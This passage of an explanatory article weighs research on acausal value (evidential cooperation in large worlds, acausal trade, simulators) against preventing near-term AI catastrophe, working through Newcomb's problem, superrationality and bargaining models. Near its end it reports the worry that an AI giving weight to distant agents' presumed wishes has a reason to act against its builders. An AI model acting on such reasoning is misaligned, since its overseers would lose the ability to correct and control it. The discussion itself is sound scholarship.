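# Weighing acausal value against preventing near-term catastrophe in AI alignment research

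## What is being weighed against what?

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it aims to prevent near-term catastrophe, meaning human extinction, takeover by misaligned AI, or another irreversible loss of humanity's prospects within the coming years or decades. A much smaller body of writing, mostly by philosophers, decision theorists and contributors to online research forums, considers the possibility that our decisions are correlated with those of distant agents. If the universe is large enough, it contains a great many agents who reason much as we do, nearly all of them in places that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some of these writers suspect that most of the value that depends on our choices lies in those places, and that research on this possibility might deserve effort that now goes to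 preventing disasters on Earth.

Acausal value is value we could gain or lose through a non-causal connection between our choices and those of distant agents. The case for taking it seriously depends on a claim from cosmology, that these agents exist, and a claim from decision theory, that our choices bear on what they do. It also depends on people caring about what happens that far away.

### Causal reach and large worlds

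Our causal reach is everything our actions can physically affect. Nothing travels faster than light, so we can affect only what light sent from Earth today could reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, that light will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The space still ahead of it grows too fast for it ever to arrive. In a static universe, it would eventually reach any galaxy.

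The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that point at 16.5 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light now reaching us set out just after the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years before any signal we send today. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the region we can affect is about (16.5/46.4)³, or 4.5 percent, of the region we can see, and the share is falling. Astronomers usually describe the same boundary from the receiving end. According to Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8, whose light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength, are crossing it now. We will keep receiving old light from them, but we will never see them as they are today, and by symmetry nothing we send today will reach them. Places more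 than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, even by signals that left at the beginning of the universe.

These numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps the expansion accelerating. Ord cautions that this model is not settled, and that the limits might not hold if physicists replaced it with one in which the acceleration stops. In that case we could reach more of our own universe, but still not any others that might exist.

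A large world is a universe or multiverse big enough to contain very many agents who reason much as we do, most of them outside our causal reach. Several quite different hypotheses would each give us one:

- Infinite space: the galaxies carry on without end beyond the horizon, much as they do within it.
- Eternal inflation: the rapid expansion that preceded our Big Bang keeps producing further universes, some with different particles and physical constants.
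- Quantum branches: on Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality.
- The mathematical multiverse: the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that every structure mathematics can describe exists physically, and that ours is one of them.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list, and even infinite space is an extrapolation. Ellis (2006), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, points out that horizons limit what observation can establish about the universe on the largest scales, although most matter must lie out of sight unless the universe is unusually small. Nautilus' *Could the universe be finite* treats infinity as a reasonable default, since nobody has found an edge or a closed shape. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites tentative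 polls in which between 10 and 50 percent of physicists accepted many-worlds. Many-worlds may also add less than it seems to, because if each branch counts only in proportion to its quantum weight, the expected amount of advanced civilisation may be the same with or without the branches, as Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*.

On Tegmark's hypothesis, everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do, which makes it hard to say why one act is better than another. Oesterheld mentions this problem, but also gives a reason to plan for a large world without being sure that we live in one. Someone who thinks other civilisations are as likely as not to exist should still give more weight to the case where they do, because their decision would then be correlated with many others and so matter more. This reasoning depends on one's values. A person who cares about average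 welfare has more influence over the average in a small universe, and could argue in the same way for giving that case more weight.

### From astronomical waste to richer universes

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* made a related argument about the reachable part of the universe, which changed what many altruists worked on long before anyone proposed redirecting effort towards unreachable agents. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, has something like 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay in settling it loses roughly a hundred trillion possible lives. Bostrom thought the number of lives would be far higher if minds could run on computers.

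Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this argument appears to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can influence last years or decades, so a delay loses a minute fraction of the available value and extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth as much as one percent of the whole period, or more than ten million years of delay. This reasoning led many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, to prioritize preventing catastrophe. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted accordingly. According to the forum encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, writers in these debates now typically use the phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed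 expansion, and no longer for the value lost through delay.

According to a forum post on the feasibility of space colonisation, Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did not find the argument robust enough to play an overwhelming role in his beliefs and actions. It is still the benchmark in this debate. Awkwardly, its force comes from how much is at stake, so anyone moved by 10²³ people should be moved even more by a larger number, if a larger one is attainable.

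The computer scientist Wei Dai first explored that thought in a 2014 post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, which imagined a person's competing moral views as delegates in a parliament who can trade votes. Before learning what kind of universe it was in, the total utilitarian delegate should have agreed to give up influence in small universes in return for influence in vast ones. Our universe seems to be small, in the sense that it can support only a finite amount of computation, so perhaps the delegate should honour the bargain and care less about waste here.

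For readers who would not accept that bargain, Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, offered another line of thought. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that something like Tegmark's mathematical multiverse is real. Then there are universes with far greater computational resources than ours.
2. Some of them probably contain simulations of our universe, either because somebody built one or because a sufficiently enormous universe happens to include a process that amounts to one.
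3. The inhabitants of some of these simulations may be able to get out, or to affect the universe outside. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might let them out from altruism, or because they want company.
4. Simulation may not even be necessary. A universe could contain a halting oracle, a device that settles questions no ordinary computer can, such as whether a given program ever stops. Some of the questions put to it may have answers that depend on what we decide. A superintelligence might also reason its way to our decisions without simulating us step by step.
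5. More value may therefore be at stake in those universes than in the whole of ours, and some of it may turn on what we do.

The argument depends heavily on the conditional at its start, and Dai gives no probability for it or for any later step. The argument lists ways in which the usual accounting could be leaving out its largest entry. Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later disagreed about how much larger that entry could be, given uncertainty about which universes matter.

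Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us that would first determine whether trying to influence richer universes was advisable, and only then spend a fraction of our universe's resources searching for them and working out how to influence them. Dai worries that our descendants could overlook this possibility, miscalculate its expected value, or fail to work out how to value the unfamiliar beings and processes of another universe, and that no experiment would reveal the mistake. People alive now therefore have the more modest task of preserving and improving our civilisation's philosophical competence, its ability to make progress on questions that no experiment can settle. Dai sees advanced AI as the best opportunity to do this. On this view, AI systems should be good enough at philosophy to correct their users' errors, because merely deferential systems would leave those errors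 uncorrected.

When asked whether this was a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising a huge reward, Dai answered that the proposal is to get into a position where we can find out the right thing to do, not to give in to the mugger. One reader who later reviewed the post drew the same lesson, that a person with a twenty-first-century human brain should not take actions aimed mainly at other universes.

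### Two ways of choosing

Dai's fourth step relies on the idea that something could depend on our decision even if we have no causal influence on it. This idea sounds confused, and decision theorists have argued over it for half a century, mostly through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. The contents are now fixed.

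Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its adherents take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, counting correlations as well as causal effects. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take only the opaque box and $11,000 given that you take both, so an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box.

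The prisoner's dilemma brings the same disagreement closer to the matter of distant agents. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (yours first):

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the other player is a near-copy of you, with the same habits of thought, who sits in a sealed room and faces the same payoff table. You cannot communicate, you will play once, and each of you cares only about your own payoff.

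A causal decision theorist treats the near-copy's choice as a fixed unknown. If the near-copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 2q on average and defecting yields 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is. An evidential decision theorist objects to holding q fixed, because your own choice is evidence of what a mind so like yours will choose. If p is the chance that the two of you choose alike, you can expect 2p if you cooperate and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, if you defect. Cooperating is better when p is above three quarters. If p is 90 percent, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

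People call this link between the two choices acausal influence. Given what I know, my choice makes a distant agent's similar choice more likely without causing it. The size of the influence depends on the decision and on what I know. If I already knew what the near-copy had done, p would no longer matter.

Experiments will not settle this dispute, because it is about what would have happened if you had chosen differently, which no one can observe. Suppose you and your near-copy both cooperate and each receive a payoff of 2. Oesterheld concedes that a causal decision theorist can always reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have earned you 3.

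### Three routes to acausal value

Value beyond our causal reach might depend on what we do in at least three ways, each with different implications for how we should act. Writers on the subject often treat these "acausal" considerations as one.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on correlation between agents' decisions. It means promoting the values of distant agents who reason similarly, because doing so is evidence that they promote ours. Oesterheld, who developed the idea under the name multiverse-wide superrationality, gives an example in which you care only about reducing suffering and your world has little of it left. You could remove one more unit of suffering, or do a hundred units of good as judged by agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. In another universe, someone who values art lives in a world with plenty of great art and much suffering,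 which they could easily reduce. If the two of you think alike, your choice to promote their values is evidence that they will promote yours. You don't need to identify this person or predict them in detail, as long as enough people who reason as you do exist and face comparable choices.

Acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, demands more because each agent must act on a prediction of what the other will do in return. If each cooperates only when it predicts that the other will, each must predict the other's prediction of its own choice, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues showing that two computer programs can sometimes escape this loop when each has access to the other's source code. Humans have no such access to anyone, which is why discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AI. *Universes can specialize*,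 a forum post from April 2026, describes how a mature version might work. Our descendants would simulate other universes, learn what their inhabitants value, and fill our own universe with whatever it is best suited to producing, expecting others to do the same.

There is no agreed boundary between correlation and trade. Oesterheld allows that superrationality may be a special case of trade in which similarity replaces modelling. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a 2024 list of answers to common objections, notes that a party to acausal trade usually wants to verify that the partner is cooperating, while a party to ECL does not. This difference affects what to study now. If ECL works at all, people could practise it today, so there is a case for looking into it early. Where trade has to wait for machines that can model other civilisations, researchers could perhaps leave most of the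 theory to those machines.

The remaining route is through simulators. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale, and suggests that they may adjust their conduct based on models of how we behave. One such being might want us to act in a certain way because it expects another to model us and respond. If you are in a simulation, this influence is ordinary causation, because your actions physically change a computation that somebody is watching. If you are the unsimulated original, your actions are only evidence about what your simulated counterparts do. You presumably cannot tell which you are, so this is the only route that gives even a convinced causal decision theorist some reason to look beyond the visible world. It also requires the boldest guesses about psychology. A 2026 reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that Bostrom's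 framing makes many assumptions about the motives and reasoning of advanced civilisations, and that these need better grounding.

Correlation and trade also both require people to care about what happens beyond their causal reach. A commenter on *Universes can specialize* could not see how anyone benefits from goods made in another universe that can never be delivered. The reply was that the basic case depends on people caring about goods in different universes, as the post's author does and expects many others will. People with these universe-wide values care about what happens everywhere, so a large enough effect outside our causal reach would outweigh everything within it. Someone who cares only about their family, country or species has much less to gain from distant cooperation.

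### The practical question

Only a minority of AI safety resources could go to either acausal value or preventing near-term catastrophe. An engineer who builds monitoring software at an AI company, or a government testing institute, is unlikely to be considering work on the theory of correlated decisions instead. The resources that could go to either include the working years of people trained in philosophy, game theory or mathematical logic who can do several kinds of conceptual research, the grants of donors who accept something like Bostrom's 2003 argument, and some attention inside AI developers to how their models reason about other agents.

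Advocates of acausal research would use those resources to find out how strong the correlations are, what distant agents are likely to value, and which actions here would serve those values. They would also work on AI directly. Oesterheld thought that getting AI systems to reason by the right decision theory could be among the most effective projects that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) had considered. A related proposal is that developers who cannot give a system the values they intended might at least give it values that other civilisations would find easy to bargain with.

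Someone who puts preventing near-term catastrophe first would have the same people study how to detect deception in AI models, how to limit the damage a misaligned system can do, or how governments could verify an agreement to slow down. An advantage of this work is that researchers get feedback. If a method for detecting deception fails a test, for example, they can improve it.

Dai's programme may serve both goals, since research on whether AI systems can handle questions without testable answers could help to prevent a catastrophe and also prepare for decisions about other universes. Given such work, the two goals compete for resources less than they appear to, but they still compete to some extent, because a year spent estimating the values of alien civilisations does little for anyone's safety here.

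Little money and research time are at issue at present. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that together with its predecessor produced some of the literature on ECL, states in its *Overview* of the topic that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". So the choice concerns the next few researchers and grants. A donor who can fund one more year of a philosopher's time has to compare how much that year would lower the chance of disaster with how much it would improve what we, or our successors, eventually do about agents we will never meet.

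## How can a choice matter where it has no causal effect?

Oesterheld introduces ECL with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The players cannot communicate, they play once, and each cares only about their own money. They also learn from the letter that Hofstadter picked them because they think alike about such strange problems.

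Whatever the others do, you earn $5 more by sending D. But if all twenty reason that way, each gets $5, whereas if all twenty send C, each gets $38. Your choice can't make anyone else send C, but your reasoning is evidence of how people like you reason, so if it leads you to C, you should expect more Cs from the other nineteen. For each percentage point that sending C raises your estimate of the chance that each of them does too, your expected payoff rises by 38 cents, so C is the better choice once that increase exceeds about 13 points. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

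### From twenty letters to a large world

ECL applies the same reasoning to agents who will never exchange so much as a letter:

1. A large world contains very many agents who think about decisions like this one much as you do.
2. Your choice whether to help other value systems is therefore evidence about what those agents choose.
3. Many of them hold values different from yours, and care about what happens in your part of the world.
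4. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to its own. If all of them help whenever that is so, every value system gets more of what it wants than if each had served only itself.

Another agent only has to resemble us in how it handles this particular decision, and its body, history and goals can be quite different from ours. Oesterheld's rule of thumb is that when we act for some reason, we learn nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. If we help other value systems because of ECL, we learn only about agents who have also thought of something like ECL. Such agents may be rare, and Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents do not correlate with us at all. If a billion others remain, and our helping makes each of them one percentage point more likely to help, we can still expect ten million more helpers.

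This influence disappears if you already know too much about the others. In one variant of Hofstadter's game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will send D. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so the argument for C no longer holds. Oesterheld therefore sees few uses for superrationality among people on Earth, who have plenty of other evidence about each other. We know almost nothing about what distant agents have decided, so our own choice can still be evidence about theirs.

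The claim that similar reasoners hold different values depends on separating means from ends. A decision theory is a method for pursuing goals, and agents with quite different goals can use the same one. Even twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would do better, by their own standards, if they all cooperated. Oesterheld also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both take non-causal considerations seriously, have very different values. Two people from one online community are weak evidence about the multiverse, but it is hard to deny that similar reasoners can, in principle, hold different values.

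You can't expect to do even better by adopting a policy that favours you in particular. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who settles on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has any reason to adopt that policy, but the other players share Dennis's wish to be the exception. His reasoning is therefore evidence that each of them will make an exception for themselves, and then everyone defects.

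An agent that cares only about its own experiences, or about keeping certain rules, cannot take part in acausal cooperation. Others must be able to work out roughly what a participant values and have some power to promote it. Cooperation must also offer gains, which it usually does if returns diminish or if different places offer different opportunities.

### When helping pays

A simple case shows how much correlation ECL requires. Suppose a large world contains two value systems, and every agent chooses between serving its own and helping the other. An agent that helps gives up c units of value by its own standards and produces b units by the other's. Your influence on an agent is the amount by which your helping raises the probability that it helps, so your influence on yourself is 1. Let S be your total influence on agents who share your values, including yourself, and D your total influence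 on the others.

If you help, you should expect S more helpers on your own side, which costs your values cS. You should also expect D more helpers on the other side, which brings your values bD. So you should help when

bD > cS, or equivalently D/S > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping pays as long as D is more than a third of S:

| S | D | Benefit (bD) | Cost (cS) | Net effect of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
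| 10 million | 5 million | 15 million | 10 million | +5 million |
| 10 million | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | −7 million |
| 5 million | 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 5 million | +2.5 million |
| 5 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 5 million | −3.5 million |

The lower half of the table repeats the upper half with every influence halved. This halves the stakes but doesn't change the right choice, because the ratio of S to D stays the same. Someone who discovers that all the correlations are much weaker than they thought therefore has no reason to switch from helping to not helping, but they do have a reason if they discover that they are correlated mainly with agents who already share their values.

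The condition also yields the threshold of three quarters for the near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and S is 1 because you have no allies to influence. If the two of you choose alike with probability p, D is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so cooperating is worthwhile when 2(2p − 1) > 1.

Oesterheld derives a similar rule for two agents, in which the benefit must exceed the cost divided by your influence on the other agent. If each is 80 percent likely to match the other's choice, that influence is 0.6, and the benefit must exceed five thirds of the cost. In this rule, weaker correlation does increase the benefit required for a given cost, because your own action, which you control completely, is the whole of S, whereas in a large world it is a negligible part.

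The explainer that accompanies *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* has a toy model that shows both effects. Of a million agents, 10,000 share your values, including you. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or have $3 spread evenly over the values of all million. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points if that agent shares your values, and by 0.1 points if it doesn't. That makes S about 21, of which 1 is your influence on yourself, and D 990. If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21. If you share, they receive 1 percent of $3 from each of about 1,011 agents, or roughly $30, so sharing is better for them. In the notation above, b is 3 cents, c is 97 cents, and D/S is 47, which is above the threshold of 32.

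If we halve the correlations with others in this model, sharing is still worth more than taking the dollar, about $15 compared with $11. But if the correlations fall below roughly a tenth of the assumed values, taking the dollar is worth more, because the dollar you control directly is no longer a small part of the total. So the strength of the correlations makes no difference to the choice only if the population is large enough, as it is when S is in the millions.

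D could also be negative, if your helping made agents on the other side less likely to help. Oesterheld doubts that minds which invert the conclusions of others are common, and argues mathematically that only positive correlations can accumulate across a large population. If helping counts as 1 and not helping as 0, the covariances between an average agent's decision and those of the n − 1 others can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4, but never to less than −1/4. This bound applies to the population as a whole and does not rule out a D that is small compared with S. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers such a D plausible.

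### Helping agents who cannot help you

Ordinary cooperation depends on people returning favours, so they watch each other, reward helpers and shun cheats. In ECL, the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. Oesterheld describes a ladder of players, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player down. No one can repay the player above. But if the players think alike and do not know their positions, a player's choice to give is evidence that the player above also gives, and expecting $5 is better than keeping $2.

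The arrangement breaks down if the players know their positions. The top player keeps the $2 because no one above could give them anything. The next player foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. Oesterheld proposes that players commit to giving before they learn their positions, or decide as if they had. Decision theorists call deciding this way updatelessness.

On the scale of the universe, this reasoning implies that a powerful civilisation should treat a weaker one well even if the weaker one can never do anything for it, because the powerful one might itself be at the mercy of someone stronger who reasons the same way. Oesterheld allows excluding only agents who do not practise superrational cooperation at all, since excluding them is no evidence that anyone will exclude you. Adopting any narrower rule that suits your own side is evidence that others are adopting rules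 that exclude you. Pretending to help doesn't work either, because it suggests that agents elsewhere are pretending too.

### Choosing a compromise

In these examples every agent has two options, and one of them plainly counts as helping. Real agents have many options, and not the same ones. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who think alike, own different amounts of cake, and can send each other pieces but not messages:

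| Player | Taste | Starts with | Could end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
| 2 | Likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| 3 | Likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

All three players prefer the last column to what they started with, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. Player 1 has no obvious way to tell how much vanilla to expect after sending away some strawberry.

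Oesterheld's answer is that all participants should adopt the same substitute goal, a compromise utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent wants them. If the compromise is never to rank one option below another that every participant likes no better, then by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi it must be a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions:

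u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each agent then does whatever most increases u* in its own part of the world. It can do this without knowing what the others are doing if each participant's utility is a sum of separate contributions from separate places. This condition holds for someone who wants to maximize total well-being, but not for someone who cares about average well-being, because the effect of one more happy life on the average depends on how many others exist and how happy they are.

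Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights λ, and choosing them is most of the difficulty. Favouring your own values wastes opportunities. Suppose two agents each have chances to gain 10 units for themselves or 11 for the other. Both come out ahead if both take the 11, but an agent that gives its own values 20 percent more weight will take the 10. Equal weights are hard to define because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's numbers by 100 doesn't change its preferences but lets it dominate the sum. Rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would then devote half of a fortune to the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so the millionaire would have no reason to join the compromise.

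Oesterheld therefore looks for weights that give every participant the same expected gain from the compromise, but acknowledges that it is not yet clear how to measure that gain. This would make ECL quite different from impartial morality, because participants in a compromise usually count in proportion to what they can contribute. Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would find it unethical to weight a billionaire's interests far above a beggar's.

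Oesterheld also thought it promising to scale each utility function by its variance, roughly how widely its values spread across the possible outcomes. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example where this rule fails. Player 1 can give up 1 unit so that player 2 gains 3, while player 2 is already doing everything possible for player 1. The two utility functions have the same variance, so the rule weights them equally and requires player 1 to make the sacrifice. Player 1 ends up worse off than with no compromise, so a rational player would decline. On the ladder, however, Oesterheld wants players to help others who cannot help them. The two positions are compatible only if players are unsure enough of their own place to expect a gain.

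### ECL as bargaining

Treutlein proposes to select the compromise directly, as negotiators would, and work out the weights afterwards. In his simplest example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility equals the number of units spent on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units spent on them in one place give him a utility of √(2x). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2.

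Both can do better, because the last units that Bob spends on himself achieve less for him than the first units that Alice could spend on him. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal. Under this solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice ends up with 11.3 and Bob with 3.8.

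Agents in ECL do not bargain, but Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The Nash solution follows from a few plausible axioms and is simple to state. Treutlein also finds more than ten times as many academic papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He admits that this may only reflect Nash's fame and the fact that Nash's solution came first. The papers also all come from Earth, so they are weak evidence about what economists elsewhere would find natural.

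The full model adds uncertainty. Each player is a causally isolated universe, with a type that specifies the values of its inhabitants and what they are able to do. Players know their own type and hold beliefs about how common the others are. Treutlein also makes these assumptions:

- Utilities are sums of separate contributions from each universe.
- The number of agents is finite, although he thinks an infinite universe the likeliest setting for ECL.
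- All players start from the same prior probabilities over types, and everyone knows this.
- Each player makes a single commitment and does not revise it later.
- Players choose by evidential decision theory, and some dependence between their decisions already exists. Treutlein does not try to explain where it comes from or how to measure it.

With very many players, what you do for yourself in your own universe hardly affects your total, and a compromise benefits your type if

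(probability that another player has the other type) × (what you gain when that type compromises) > (probability that another player has your type) × (what you lose when your type compromises).

This is the condition bD > cS again, with beliefs about types instead of influence. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can also reflect doubts about whether other agents are similar enough. If you are certain that everyone shares your type, no trade is possible.

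One of his examples shows why the number of players matters. Each player can produce either 2 units for both of two types or 3 units for its own type alone, and other players are equally likely to be of either type. If all players make the same choice, a player with one other participant gets 4 units from cooperation and an average of 4.5 from selfishness. With ten others, cooperation yields 22 and selfishness an average of 18.

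The gains also depend on how common each type thinks the other is. In a version where utility grows with the square root of resources, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that each type assigns to the other, so halving that probability removes about three quarters of the gains. If utility grows with the logarithm of resources, which flattens out faster, the gains shrink less.

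Treutlein proves that all players must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that the range of possible outcomes has smooth boundaries. The result supports Oesterheld's hunch that players miss out on gains when they use biased weights.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing course while the others stay put, and in this setting that means everyone serves only their own values. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium instead, in which each player's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. He proves that any combination of actions that leaves every type at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so the Nash bargaining solution is one too.

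That shows such agents can coherently expect mutual cooperation from each other, but it gives them little reason to do so, because the theorem also allows many other outcomes. Universal selfishness is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every compromise that improves on it, however lopsided. Treutlein himself says the concept does little to narrow down what to believe about other players.

One remaining problem is that bargaining theory requires a disagreement point, the outcome if no deal is reached, and it is unclear what that would be when no one is negotiating. The natural candidate is the outcome where everyone pursues their own values. Alternatively, players could choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining position, but then the resulting compromise can leave some of them worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values.

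A subset of players may also break away if a private compromise serves them better than the general one, and the Nash solution does not always prevent this. Treutlein shows that some stable compromise always exists if a breakaway group expects the outsiders to choose, from the responses that are Pareto-optimal for them, the one that is worst for the group. If the outsiders would instead go back to serving themselves, there may be no stable compromise. An agent who accepts ECL would then have to work out which coalition it belongs to and what that coalition wants.

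*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* mentions unpublished work which concludes that agents' options differ too much for ECL to be relevant. It argues that agents can avoid this problem by making a very general commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone else who practises ECL. Agents with quite different options could all make that commitment. One commenter was unconvinced and called the claim a huge crux. The argument does depend heavily on whether other minds would find this commitment as natural as its proponents do, and Treutlein's model contains no theorem about that.

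### Is this just acausal trade?

Treutlein sees "no principled distinction" between ECL and acausal trade, although ECL is meant to let humans rely on similarity, while an acausal trader has to predict its partner and check that it is cooperating. To decide whether to help, you have to estimate what a similar but not identical mind would do, in a similar but not identical situation, given that you help. That mind is trying to estimate the same thing about you. Neither of you can settle your beliefs about the other before choosing, because what you should believe depends partly on what you will choose. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

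A commenter on the list of objections reached a similar view from an example. Suppose you and another agent used to think alike, but you now practise ECL and the other agent does not. Your new reasoning may have broken the correlation it relies on. You therefore need reason to think that the correlation persists once you take it into account, and working that out may be much like reasoning as an acausal trader does.

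Someone replying in the same discussion was confused about exactly how acausal trade and ECL are related but pointed to some practical differences. Knowing more about a partner helps an acausal trader, whereas in ECL it can weaken the link between your choice and theirs, as it does with the postal worker. ECL also does not need a partner that makes predictions, since in principle your choice could be evidence about a falling rock. Acausal traders may also have an incentive to commit first so that others have to adapt to them, and it is hard to see what such a race would mean in pure ECL.

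These differences hold in extreme cases. If the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical situation, you don't need to model it beyond knowing that it is a copy. But ECL promises the largest gains with agents who have different values and options, so you have to estimate what they would do. This weakens the claim that people can practise ECL now and leave trade to their successors, but it doesn't refute it, because people regularly cooperate on rough guesses about similar minds.

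### What proponents recommend today

Proponents can't list the values of distant agents in detail, so they favour actions that would suit a wide range of them. Their main recommendation is to make AI systems willing to cooperate with agents whose values differ from their own, and to practise ECL if it turns out to be sound. They focus on AI because civilisations that build advanced AI will probably hand it much of their power to help or harm other value systems. They want AI systems to cooperate whether or not those systems end up sharing human goals, because a misaligned AI that cooperates would still benefit other agents, and humans benefit if civilisations elsewhere take the same precaution. Some also consider the work urgent, but that depends on whether later people or AI systems would reach the same conclusions unaided.

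Oesterheld also draws conclusions for people who never go near an AI laboratory:

- **Stop pulling against other values.** If you care more about suffering than most people do, and campaign to shift attention to it from art or nature, you get evidence that people with the opposite priorities are doing the reverse elsewhere. The efforts cancel out. Oesterheld makes an exception for societies whose values are far from what superrational agents generally want.
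- **Promote widely shared concerns.** Distant agents are more likely to care about welfare or fairness than about a particular nation or holy book. Moral pluralism and careful reflection on values are good bets for the same reason.
- **Encourage cooperation between others.** Suppose two parties on Earth face the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, and their values are equally common in the large world. An outsider who practises ECL should care about the sum of their payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The outsider then has a reason to bring them together even with no personal stake in the result.

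A considerate person might follow much of this advice anyway, so ECL's recommendation about AI could make the largest difference to how people spend their time. But proponents have the least to offer in practice there. One commenter on the list of objections argued that decision theory has too many open problems for anyone to write the right theory into an AI in time, and that it would be better to make AI systems philosophically competent and let them work it out, much as Dai proposes. The person who replied agreed with a lot of this and gave a lack of exciting ideas for interventions as one reason for not working on the agenda full-time.

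The work could also do harm, because an AI that gives weight to the presumed wishes of distant agents has one more reason to act against the people who built it. One objection acknowledged in the list is that efforts to make AI practise ECL might reduce the chance of aligning it with human intentions. Treutlein also warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

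## Should we act on evidential reasoning if it is probably wrong?

ECL treats a correlation as a reason to act even where the act has no causal effect, and most specialists in decision theory think this is a mistake. A 2020 survey asked academic philosophers about Newcomb's problem, which 1,071 of them knew well enough to answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 percent favoured one, and 31 percent gave some other answer. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers survey results*, breaks the answers down by field. Of 48 decision theorists, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one. One-boxers were ahead only in aesthetics and in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, each with fewer than twenty respondents.

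Someone who defers to the specialists should conclude that EDT is probably, but not certainly, wrong. According to an argument called the evidentialist's wager, the remaining chance that it is right can be enough to determine what we should do.

### The case against each theory

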